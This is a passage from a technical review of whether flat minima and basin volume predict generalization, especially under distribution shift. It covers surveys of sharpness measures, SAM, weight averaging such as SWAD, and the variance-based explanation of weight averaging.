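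Total volume may behave differently from the volume of individual basins. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites the glass-relaxation study of grokking as finding that the number of available parameter settings does not drop sharply between memorization and generalization. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' measurements if many small basins contain general solutions.

In a separate experiment on modular addition, EleutherAI found that volume generally fell during training, but the final volume didn't predict which networks would generalize. Networks with ReLUs had similar volumes to networks with GELUs, a smoother alternative, although more of the GELU networks grokked.

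Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether flatness causes grokking by training small transformers on modular addition with SAM, weight decay, both or neither. SAM alone produced the flattest solutions, but none of its 180 runs generalized. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized, despite ending in much sharper solutions. Adding SAM to weight decay reduced the number of epochs needed to generalize by up to a factor of four.

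Part of the difference in sharpness may come from more confident outputs, because weights can keep growing without weight decay. Comparing SAM against no regularization avoids most of this problem. In a one-layer transformer adding modulo 97, SAM at its largest radius reduced the top Hessian eigenvalue from about 0.0017 to 0.00001 but raised test accuracy only from 26% to 34%.

Harwani also constructs two ReLU networks that show that flatness can fail to distinguish memorizing from generalizing. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the right output is the product of the first two entries. One network has a hidden unit for each training example and outputs zero for any other input. The other has a hidden unit for each of the four combinations of the first two signs, and is right on every input. Each training example activates exactly one unit in either network, and the trace of the Hessian,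 a measure of flatness, is the same for both. But once the training set is large enough, the second network has smaller weights overall, so weight decay favours it.

### Why the relation changes direction

In the comparison between 60 and 60,000 images, the network trained on the full dataset has used information that the 60 images don't contain. Its high accuracy may come from that information and have nothing to do with its basin. This is a fair objection to using the result as a guide to practice, because training on 60 images never produces such a network. The comparison is still evidence against the flat minima hypothesis as a universal claim, which covers every solution that fits the 60 images, however it was found.

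The extra information might also be why the basin is smaller. Fan and colleagues tested this by adding either wrongly labelled images or the same number of correctly labelled ones to subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both shrank the basin on the original data, so fitting more examples seems to account for some of the shrinkage. But wrong labels shrank it more, and on MNIST an extra 3% was enough for a noticeable effect. For the same number of added images, the better network therefore had the larger basin, as the flat minima hypothesis predicts. Both networks still had smaller basins than one trained on the original images alone, although correct labels raise test accuracy and wrong labels lower it.

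Volume plausibly reflects, in part, how much a network has learned beyond the examples used to measure it. Fitting additional images doesn't automatically change the volume, because the measurement ignores whether nearby networks still classify those images correctly. But a network that fits many more images may need a more detailed boundary between the classes, which would make its outputs more sensitive to small changes in the weights. The effect of this extra detail on test performance depends on whether the additional images were labeled correctly.

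Changing the batch size or using SAM adds no labels, so differences in volume are more likely to reflect how securely the network fits its training examples. A wider margin around those examples should help with similar test examples. On modular arithmetic, by contrast, a network can learn the general rule from the same examples, but the rule requires more precise weights.

The same reasoning suggests that volume could mispredict performance on shifted data. Suppose one network trains only on red circles and blue squares, while another also trains on blue circles and red squares. The second would do better when colour stops predicting shape. But if extra correct labels shrink basins here as they did on MNIST, the second network's basin would also be smaller when measured on the original data, so the network with the larger basin would generalize worse. Fan and colleagues didn't test this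 case, since their added images came from the original distribution.

### Unseen and rebalanced data

Fan and colleagues also kept trained networks fixed and added new images to the dataset used to calculate the loss. Volumes fell rapidly, and many networks soon had no basin because their loss exceeded the threshold. Following the decline further required much higher thresholds. Among networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, those with higher test accuracy kept slightly larger volumes, and this link became clearer with more added images. On the swiss roll, the less accurate networks tended to lose volume faster.

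These links are weaker evidence than they seem. The volume of a basin measured on new labelled images depends on how well the network classifies those images, so it partly reflects the generalization it is supposed to predict. The new images also came from the same distribution as the training set.

The closest Fan and colleagues came to a distribution shift was changing the class proportions. They trained networks on imbalanced subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then measured the basin volumes on smaller, balanced subsets. The volumes shrank, but they grew when images were added to restore the original imbalance, a rare case of a basin growing with more data.

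This could happen if the network fits rare classes less securely. Suppose that, along one direction, the loss has a curvature of 1 on a common class and 100 on a rare one. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data, the average curvature is 10.9. If the same network is measured on data where that class makes up half, the average is 50.5 and the basin is less than half as wide along that direction, even though the network's answers haven't changed.

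The experiment shows that a basin's size depends on the mix of data used to measure it. Fan and colleagues didn't compare volume with accuracy after the change, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks with larger basins on the imbalanced data do better on the balanced data. Scherlis and Belrose's version of volume could make such a test easier because it doesn't need labels. Researchers could measure it on ordinary and shifted images and check whether either value predicts OOD error among networks with the same ID accuracy.

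## Surveys of many trained models

Sharpness takes much less computation to calculate than basin volume, so researchers can compare it with accuracy across hundreds or thousands of networks. Some surveys have made this comparison using accuracy on shifted data. In the sharpness correlations below, a positive sign means that sharper networks do worse, as the flat minima hypothesis predicts.

### Networks trained from scratch

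In *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained small and medium-sized networks in over 10,000 configurations and calculated more than 40 measures using only the networks and their training data. For CIFAR-10, they trained three kinds of convolutional classifier from scratch, varying the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and regularization. They used the measures to predict the generalization gap, with test accuracy measured on ordinary test images, the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, or a related set called CIFAR-10-P.

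On both shifted sets, many sharpness measures correlated positively with the gap, often more strongly than on ordinary test images. The sign of the correlation was also more consistent for sharpness measures than for other types of measure, such as those based on the size of the weights.

These correlations could arise because a training setting affects both sharpness and the gap. Nakai and colleagues tested this in a limited set of cases. They scored how much each measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap, once the difference in their training settings is known. Scores run from 0 (no help) to 1 (certainty). The best sharpness measure scored 0.001 on ordinary test images, 0.046 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.074 on CIFAR-10-P. No other measure scored higher on the two shifted sets. A measure that ordered 63% of pairs correctly would score about 0.046 if both orders were equally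 likely. Sharpness therefore adds a little information about the gap on corrupted images.

The survey extends *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020), which compared a similar number of measures and networks on ordinary test data. Some sharpness measures did well there by Kendall's τ, averaged over many experimental settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that an average can hide complete failures. It tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each measure by the setting where it did worst. None did better than chance, and for every measure there was some change of settings where it always mispredicted whether the generalization gap would grow or shrink.

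This standard is strict because a measure that fails in one setting out of a hundred scores as badly as one that fails in all of them. Nakai and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of mistakes when only one setting changes. When only the learning rate changed, most measures often ranked networks wrongly, though some sharpness measures did better than most on corrupted images.

### Fine-tuned networks

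VLCS combines photographs from four collections. For both PACS and VLCS, Nakai and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on all but one of the domains. The table gives Kendall's τ between several sharpness measures and the gap. "ID" refers to test images from the training domains and "OOD" to images from the held-out domain.

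| Sharpness measure | PACS, ID | PACS, OOD | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue of the Hessian | −0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Trace of the Hessian | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| Rise in loss under noise proportional to each weight | −0.51 | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Rise in loss after one uphill step | −0.31 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Largest such rise relative to step length | +0.31 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.12 |

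Most signs are the reverse of those on CIFAR-10-C, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps. The exception is the last measure, which Nakai and colleagues call adaptive sharpness, although it doesn't scale perturbations to each weight. The third measure is closer to the usual meaning of that term.

Something about the fine-tuned networks or their training must cause the reversal, rather than the distribution shift itself, because the same measures are also negative on ID images. In PACS they are more strongly negative there than on OOD images.

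These results also rest on far fewer networks than the headline number. Four learning rates and three weight decay strengths give 12 networks for each held-out domain, or 48 for each dataset. If sharpness and the gap were unrelated, τ would typically differ from zero by about 0.22 with 12 networks, and by about 0.11 after averaging over four independent sets. The four sets aren't independent, though, because they share most of their training domains. The values near −0.3 are therefore probably real, but those near −0.1 could easily be noise.

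Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained network already lies in a broad, flat region, and that adapting it to a target domain may require a sharper, more specialized minimum inside that region. This could explain why sharper networks do better on the domains they trained on, but it is less clear why specialization would help on the held-out domain, which fine-tuning never uses.

### The earlier survey of transformers

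Three years earlier, Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that flatter fine-tuned networks can do worse on shifted data. They mostly studied transformers, and used adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation to the size of the weight. Their main version uses the worst perturbation that changes every weight by at most a small fraction, such as 0.2%, and another averages over random perturbations. They calculated both versions with and without normalizing the network's outputs, because normalizing removes the effect of its confidence.

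One group consisted of 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%. Another consisted of CLIP, an image model pre-trained on a much larger dataset, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The shifted test sets were ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers). The table gives τ between sharpness and test error, with worst-case sharpness measured at a radius of 0.002 and average sharpness at the smallest radius tested.

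| Networks and sharpness measure | ImageNet | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst case, normalized | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| From scratch, worst case, not normalized | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| From scratch, average, normalized | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| From scratch, average, not normalized | −0.55 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.57 |
| CLIP, worst case, normalized | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
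| CLIP, worst case, not normalized | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| CLIP, average, normalized | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| CLIP, average, not normalized | 0.13 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.67 |

For the networks trained from scratch, the result depends on the definition of sharpness. Normalizing the outputs changes the correlation between average sharpness and error from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results for CLIP are much more consistent. Across all 12 combinations of definition and radius, 33 of the 36 correlations on these three shifted sets are negative, so flatter networks usually did worse. On ImageNet itself, sharpness and error were nearly unrelated.

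A third group contains 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The shifted data came from HANS, a test set on which a network fails if it relies on shortcuts such as shared words. For example, "the lawyer saw the judge" doesn't follow from "the judge saw the lawyer", although the words are the same. All the copies had similar accuracy on MNLI, but their error on one part of HANS ranged from 45% to 95%.

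Worst-case sharpness didn't identify the better copies. Its correlation with MNLI error was at most 0.05, and on HANS all 18 correlations were negative, from −0.24 to −0.07. The correlations for average-case sharpness ranged more widely, from −0.58 to +0.24. They were negative on the parts of HANS that test shared words and shared word sequences but positive on a part that tests grammatical units, which makes the measure of little use for choosing a network.

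The 2026 survey supports the main result for fine-tuning with a different architecture and different shifts, and confirms that no single measure works everywhere. Its positive correlations on corrupted images agree only partly with the earlier work. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. All 16 versions of non-adaptive sharpness correlated positively with error on CIFAR-10-C, but only weakly (0.04 to 0.24). Each correlation was slightly weaker than the same measure's correlation with error on ordinary test images, whereas Nakai and colleagues often found stronger correlations under the shift. In the same ResNets, adaptive sharpness without normalization mostly correlated negatively with error.

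### How the learning rate can reverse a correlation

A high learning rate tends to lead training to flatter solutions, because large steps are unstable in a steep valley. It can also affect accuracy in ways unrelated to flatness, by improving the features a network learns from scratch or by damaging existing features during fine-tuning. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that small learning rates keep a fine-tuned network close to CLIP's original features, which are more robust because they come from a much larger dataset.

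The following made-up case has the same sharpness values in both settings.

| Network | Learning rate | Sharpness | OOD error, trained from scratch | OOD error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| B | high | 3 | 21% | 41% |
| C | low | 5 | 30% | 30% |
| D | low | 6 | 31% | 31% |

At a fixed learning rate, the flatter network always has slightly lower error. When the networks train from scratch, the flatter network has lower error in all six pairs, so τ = 1. In fine-tuning, it has lower error in the two pairs with equal learning rates but higher error in the four pairs with different learning rates, so the correlation is negative, with τ = (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33.

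Several results fit this account. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, in both the CLIP networks and networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The CLIP networks that used higher learning rates also had higher errors on the shifted sets, but not on ImageNet.

The tables by Nakai and colleagues allow a more direct check because they separate comparisons in which only the learning rate varies from those in which only weight decay varies. The top eigenvalue's correlation with the OOD gap is −0.36 on PACS and −0.39 on VLCS when the learning rate varies, but −0.08 and −0.17 when weight decay varies. For the trace, the correlations are −0.36 and −0.44 when the learning rate varies and exactly zero on both datasets when weight decay varies. For noise proportional to each weight, they are −0.31 and −0.28 when the learning rate varies and +0.08 and +0.21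 when weight decay varies.

Most of the reversal therefore comes from comparing different learning rates. The comparisons at a fixed learning rate can't show that flatter networks are better either, because each involves only three networks, and weight decay may have changed those networks very little. As additional evidence, networks whose weights moved farther from their pre-trained values had larger OOD gaps, with a τ of 0.23 on PACS and 0.32 on VLCS. We would expect this if large changes to the weights damage useful features, which doesn't require the specialized sharp minima that Nakai and colleagues propose.

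Varying other settings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that batch size, momentum and, in some networks, weight decay also control how much random noise training adds, so a survey that varies all of them may mostly be measuring one effect. Their BERT networks all had the same settings, so the negative correlations there must have another cause. Even among these networks, sharpness doesn't predict performance in the expected direction.

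### Pre-training, augmentation and the choice of measure

Surveys that pool pre-trained networks with networks trained from scratch can give misleading results. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared vision transformers trained only on ImageNet with others pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset. The pre-trained group generalized better but had much higher worst-case sharpness. The extra data is an obvious explanation for the better generalization, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a sharper basin itself helps.

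The reversal also occurs without pre-training. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 small vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, nearly every version of sharpness correlated negatively with error on both ordinary and corrupted images. The strongest correlations were −0.68 and −0.63, respectively. The ResNets had the same training data and similar settings, so the architecture matters too.

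Data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, has a similar effect. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharpness closely tracked ordinary test error. Pooling the groups lowered τ to 0.30 with normalized outputs and reversed its sign, to −0.36, without normalization. One likely reason is that the survey measures sharpness on unaltered images, while networks trained with augmentation minimized the loss on altered ones. Augmentation can then change sharpness and accuracy through separate mechanisms. On corrupted images, the groups overlapped and the relationship between sharpness and error was even less clear.

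The sign of the correlation can also depend on whether the target is OOD error or the generalization gap. Nakai and colleagues use only the gap between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on the held-out one. A higher learning rate might raise the first by nine points and the second by three, which would widen the gap but lower the OOD error, so their tables don't show whether sharper fine-tuned networks make fewer mistakes. Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly use test error and report similar trends for the gap, so the choice of target doesn't explain why they found no consistent positive correlation in their networks.

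Their analysis of a simpler model suggests that no definition of sharpness can be right for all data. The model is a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than one with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by the average measure (3 against 4.5), but sharper by the worst-case measure (3 against 1.5). The first kind of solution tends to generalize better if only a few inputs matter, and the second if all inputs matter about equally. In an experiment where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the average measure reached a τ of about 0.8 with test loss, but choosing that measure requires knowing something about the data.

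### Accuracy on ordinary test data as a baseline

Because OOD accuracy usually follows ID accuracy, as Miller and colleagues found, a sharpness measure is useful in practice only if it adds something to ID accuracy, which is easy to measure. A partial rank correlation can test this. If S is sharpness, I is ID error and O is OOD error, the correlation between S and O after controlling for I is

(τ_SO − τ_SI τ_IO) / √((1 − τ_SI²)(1 − τ_IO²))

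For one version of ordinary sharpness in the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation is 0.30 with ID error (τ_SI) and 0.24 with error on corrupted images (τ_SO). If the two errors had a rank correlation of 0.8 with each other, the numerator of the partial correlation would be 0.24 − 0.30 × 0.8 = 0, and sharpness would add nothing to what ID error already predicts. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't report this correlation, so 0.8 is only a plausible value. A modest positive result on corrupted images could therefore come entirely from ID accuracy.

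For the CLIP networks, by contrast, normalized worst-case sharpness has a τ_SI of 0.04 and a τ_SO of −0.41 on ImageNet-A. The partial correlation is therefore −0.37 or lower for any value of τ_IO. Sharpness does provide information here beyond ID accuracy, but the relationship is the opposite of what the flat minima hypothesis predicts, and the learning rate may be its source.

Neither survey reports a correlation that controls for ID accuracy. The BERT networks come closest to such a control because their ID accuracy hardly varies.

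Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare their measures with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, but their main results don't include sharpness. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 until training accuracy was above 99%, which gave test accuracies between 88% and 95%. ID test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on corrupted images, although it sometimes failed.

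It did worse when the new data contained classes the network had never seen. In that test, Chou and colleagues froze the network, trained a new final layer on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and measured the accuracy. The best predictors were measures of the features that the network calculates just before its final layer. One of these is effective dimension. The features of all images in one class form a cloud of points, and effective dimension measures how many directions of spread in these clouds matter for telling classes apart. Across five architectures, its correlation with accuracy was 0.68 to 0.95 on the new classes and 0.12 to 0.76 on CIFAR-10.

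Chou and colleagues then applied the idea to public ImageNet networks that each come in an older version and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. The version with higher effective dimension and higher utility, a related measure, did better on other image datasets in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy picked the better version only 37% of the time. They suggest that networks with strongly compressed features have specialized too much in their original classes.

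In-distribution (ID) accuracy is therefore a strong baseline for mild corruptions but not for every shift, and measures computed from training data can sometimes predict out-of-distribution generalization better. The result doesn't carry over directly to tests like PACS, because retraining the final layer measures whether useful features are available, while a network tested without retraining must also use them correctly.

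### Sharpness combined with complexity

Sharpness might predict generalization poorly because it leaves out complexity. PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy weights contain both the loss after a perturbation and a penalty for complexity, such as the size of the weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that Jiang and colleagues had tried two formulas combining these quantities. The formulas scored only 0.360 and 0.398 on an averaged version of Kendall's τ, and removing the weight norm made little difference.

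Cheng and colleagues avoid choosing a formula by looking at every pair of networks in which one is both flatter and less complex than the other, and counting how often that network nevertheless has the larger gap. A measure no better than chance would be wrong about half the time. They tested 16 combinations of four sharpness measures and four complexity measures, using networks with low training loss. Some of the error rates for combinations based on the trace are listed below. "Local" sharpness is the trace of the adaptive Hessian, and "wide" sharpness is the average rise in loss after adding noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half that weight's size.

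| Networks | Local sharpness and weight norm | Wide sharpness and weight norm | Wide sharpness and output size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalization | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Mixed architectures | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |

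Batch normalization is a common layer that rescales signals inside the network. In networks without it, local sharpness combined with the weight norm was often no better than guessing, while the wide version worked well in two of the three architectures. The scale of the perturbation usually mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue. When Cheng and colleagues pooled different architectures, measuring complexity by the size of the network's outputs gave the most stable results. No combination explained the results well for WideResNets without batch normalization.

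These error rates leave out every pair in which one network is flatter but more complex, so a low rate doesn't mean the method can rank all networks. The choice of target also favours output size as a predictor. Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, and test loss depends on confidence as well as the number of mistakes. If a two-class network scores the wrong class 5 points higher than the right one, the loss on that example is about 5. Doubling all the outputs raises it to about 10 without changing any answers, while the training loss stays close to zero. Output size may therefore predict the gap partly because it reflects how confident the mistakes are.

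The main results cover only ordinary test data. They suggest that studies of shifted data should test larger perturbations and include a measure of complexity, but a measure that predicts generalization well on ordinary data may not do so on shifted data. In the survey by Nakai and colleagues, the measures that worked best on ordinary test images were often not the best on corrupted ones.

### The missing measurements of volume

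These surveys measure the trace, the top eigenvalue or the rise in loss under perturbation, rather than basin volume. Networks can rank differently by these measures than by volume, so even a reliable negative correlation between sharpness and OOD error would not show whether networks in larger basins do better or worse.

*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) defines sharpness by how unevenly curvature is spread over directions, so a solution with equal curvature in all directions counts as the flattest. Among solutions with the same trace, however, that one has the smallest volume. For example, a solution with curvatures 2 and 2 is flatter by this measure than one with 3.9 and 0.1, but its quadratic basin has less than a third of the volume. Zhang and colleagues report strong correlations with the generalization gap on ordinary test data, after choosing the version of their measure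 that correlated best. If the result holds up, larger volume may not always be better among networks with the same trace. Real networks also differ in their trace, so this remains a guess until someone measures both volume and trace.

The surveys don't estimate the learning coefficient either. Nakai and colleagues include a complexity term from WAIC, a criterion based on Watanabe's theory that measures how much predictions vary under random changes to the network. On PACS and VLCS, all correlations for this term are exactly zero, as they are for the number of parameters. This suggests that the calculation gave the same value for every network and therefore didn't test whether the term predicts generalization.

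The 50 BERT networks would be good ones to measure basin volume on first. They have the same architecture, training data and settings, and their in-distribution accuracies are nearly equal, yet their error rates on one part of HANS differ by up to 50 percentage points. If the networks that fail on HANS differed in volume from those that do better, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the learning rate or to in-distribution accuracy.

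## Training for flatness and testing on shifted data

When a survey finds that flatter networks have lower OOD error, the learning rate may be the cause of both. Researchers can rule this out by training the same kind of network on the same data, with and without a method that favours flat solutions, and comparing the OOD errors. If nothing else differs, any consistent difference in error must be due to the method. But flatness may not be the reason, because the method may also change which features a network learns or how much its predictions vary between runs.

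### Two ways to reach flatter solutions

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, which tries to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters w. Finding that highest loss exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at w, and move a distance ρ straight uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
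2. Calculate the gradient at this new point, go back to w, and use that gradient for the downhill step.

With learning rate η, the update is

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖)

For small ρ, the loss at the uphill point is about L(w) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM in effect penalizes steep slopes. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation.

Weight averaging takes the mean of the parameters at several points on the training path, without changing the updates. At a fairly high learning rate, the parameters keep bouncing between the sides of a valley in the loss, so their average lies nearer the middle. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues saved the parameters at intervals and usually averaged fewer than ten copies. SWAD, from Cha and colleagues, includes the parameters from every update in the average. It starts averaging when the loss on validation images stops improving,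 and stops once that loss has stayed 20% or 30% above its value when averaging began.

### Weight averaging on new domains

Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on DomainBed, a benchmark that standardizes how researchers train and tune networks for new domains. They held out each of a dataset's domains in turn, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on the others, and tested it on the held-out one. Besides PACS and VLCS, they used OfficeHome (65 kinds of object), TerraIncognita (wild animals photographed in different places) and DomainNet (nearly 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object). The table gives accuracy on the held-out domains.

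| Training method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, published result | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary, re-run | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
| Averaging at intervals | 86.9% | 76.6% | 69.3% | 49.2% | 45.9% | 65.6% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
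| SAM and SWAD together | 87.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

SWAD beat the published baseline by 3.6 points and the re-run baseline, which trained three times as long on DomainNet, by 2.7. The smaller gain is still solid, and SWAD beat ordinary training on all five datasets. SAM beat the re-run baseline by only 0.3 points on average, but did 4.5 points worse on TerraIncognita.

In a separate experiment on PACS, Cha and colleagues also set aside test images from the training domains to measure ID accuracy. CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another, reached 97.6% on these images and 83.8% on the held-out domains. SWAD reached 97.7% and 87.1%. The difference in ID accuracy is too small to explain SWAD's lead of 3.3 points on the held-out domains.

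The same experiment gives less support to flatness as the explanation. SAM found flatter solutions than ordinary training on average, as measured by the rise in loss at a fixed distance. It raised accuracy from 96.6% to 97.4% on in-distribution images, but only from 85.3% to 85.5% on the held-out domains, a gain that was not statistically significant.

SWAD also raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.5% to 77.0%. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 38.8% on ImageNet-R and from 8.7% to 11.8% on a set of images with altered backgrounds.

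### SAM in small networks

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared Adam with eight versions of SAM, which differ mainly in how they choose the uphill step. For example, one scales the step to the size of each weight, and another perturbs only the normalization layers. They trained small networks on one domain and tested them on another without any adjustment.

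| Data and shift | Adam | SAM | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits rotated by 60° | 25.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% |
| MNIST, pixel values raised by 1 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Forest types, sites farther from water | 69.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Gender in school portraits, later years | 86.4% | 87.8% | 90.8% |

Schapiro and Zhao report average relative improvements of 4.76% for SAM and 8.01% for the best version on each dataset, equivalent to 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. Nearly two thirds of SAM's gain comes from the change in pixel values, and no version helped much on the large rotation. The best-version figures overstate what a user could expect, because the best version was chosen after the test results were known.

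The stated learning rate was 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for Adam. This is a more serious problem because the learning rate can affect OOD accuracy by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM. The main results also don't include the sharpness of the trained networks.

In a second experiment, the networks adapted to the shift gradually by training on unlabelled data from intermediate domains, using their own predictions as labels. With 50 intermediate steps, Adam reached 93.8% on the rotated digits and SAM reached 94.5%. Training on the intermediate angles therefore raised accuracy by nearly 70 points, while using SAM instead of Adam added less than one.

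### SAM with pre-trained speech models

SAM did better in *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The study trained seven detectors to distinguish real from synthetic speech, using about 25,000 clean English recordings. Six of the detectors started from pre-trained speech models. The eight test sets included new ways of faking speech, other languages and recordings degraded by transmission. The score was the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real speech it rejects.

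SAM's error rate, averaged over three runs, was lower than Adam's in 47 of the 56 combinations of detector and test set. For the detector trained from scratch, the error on degraded recordings fell from 8.1% to 4.6%. But one pre-trained detector's error on a set of English and Japanese fakes rose from 30.3% to 37.0%.

These gains are not specific to shifted data. The test set most similar to the training data comes from the same collection, although most of its fakes use methods that the detectors hadn't encountered. SAM cut the error rate on that set by an average of 31%, compared with 4% to 18% on the other seven. The reductions in percentage points were often larger under greater shifts, but mainly because the error rates were higher to begin with. SAM may simply have produced better detectors overall.

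Huang, Liu and colleagues also measured the sharpness of 24 trained systems. Sharpness correlated positively with error on all six out-of-distribution sets (Kendall's τ from 0.32 to 0.72), and the correlation was statistically significant on five. Andriushchenko and colleagues, by contrast, had found mostly negative correlations in fine-tuned image networks.

One reason for the difference may be that the speech study calculated sharpness on the labelled test recordings instead of the training data. After a small uphill step of length ρ, the loss rises by about ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient. The gradient is close to zero on data that the network fits well, but large on data that it confidently misclassifies. A detector that makes many mistakes on a test set will therefore tend to look sharp on that set, whatever the size of its basin in the training loss. The correlation is partly a result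 of measuring sharpness this way, and it can't help predict errors before labelled data from the new domain are available. The comparison between SAM and Adam doesn't have this problem.

### Flatness or variance

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accept that weight averaging works but dispute that it works by finding flat solutions. Part of their argument is that the theorem behind SWAD gives no reason for flatness to help more on new domains than on ordinary test data. According to the theorem, the loss on a new domain is at most the sum of three terms: the highest training loss near the solution, the distance between the domains, and a term for the limited number of examples. A flatter solution lowers the first term by the same amount whether or not there is a shift.

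They also compared methods directly, training on three OfficeHome domains and testing on the fourth, which contains art. SAM's solutions were about as flat as those from weight averaging, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, but they were less accurate on the art images. Combining the two gave the flattest solutions, but accuracy was no better than with averaging alone. Adding SAM did not help on DomainBed either, where it lowered SWAD's average accuracy by 1.4 points.

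SWAD's higher accuracy than SAM on PACS is what flatness would predict, because Cha and colleagues found that SWAD's solutions there were flatter than SAM's under random perturbations. But this doesn't explain why averaged solutions didn't improve when adding SAM made them even flatter.

Ramé and colleagues propose that averaging reduces variance. If M sets of weights are close together, the network with the average weights gives nearly the same output as the average of the M networks' outputs. Its expected squared error on a new input is then approximately

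bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much individual runs vary around that average, and the covariance measures how much two runs deviate from it in the same direction. If the variance is 1 and 20 runs are averaged (M = 20), the part of the error that comes from variance and covariance falls to about 0.91 when the covariance is 0.9, and to about 0.53 when it is 0.5. Averaging doesn't change the bias.

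For very wide networks, Ramé and colleagues derive that variance grows as the new inputs move away from the training inputs, because the training data constrain the predictions there less. Averaging reduces variance, so it should be especially useful under covariate shift. This would also explain why SAM and averaging don't combine well. Cha and colleagues had already suspected that SAM makes the networks along a training path too similar, and Ramé and colleagues confirmed that networks trained with SAM make less varied mistakes.

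If the variance account is right, averaging weights from separate training runs should work better than averaging along one run. To test this, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained network many times with moderately different settings. On the OfficeHome art images, the average of separate runs became more accurate than the average along one run as the number of networks grew, and the gain was larger when the networks' mistakes differed. Averaging 20 runs raised accuracy from 62.9% to 67.3%, but when each run used SAM, the average reached only 66.7%. If the settings differed too much, the weights were too far apart to average, and the averaged network could be less accurate than the individual networks.

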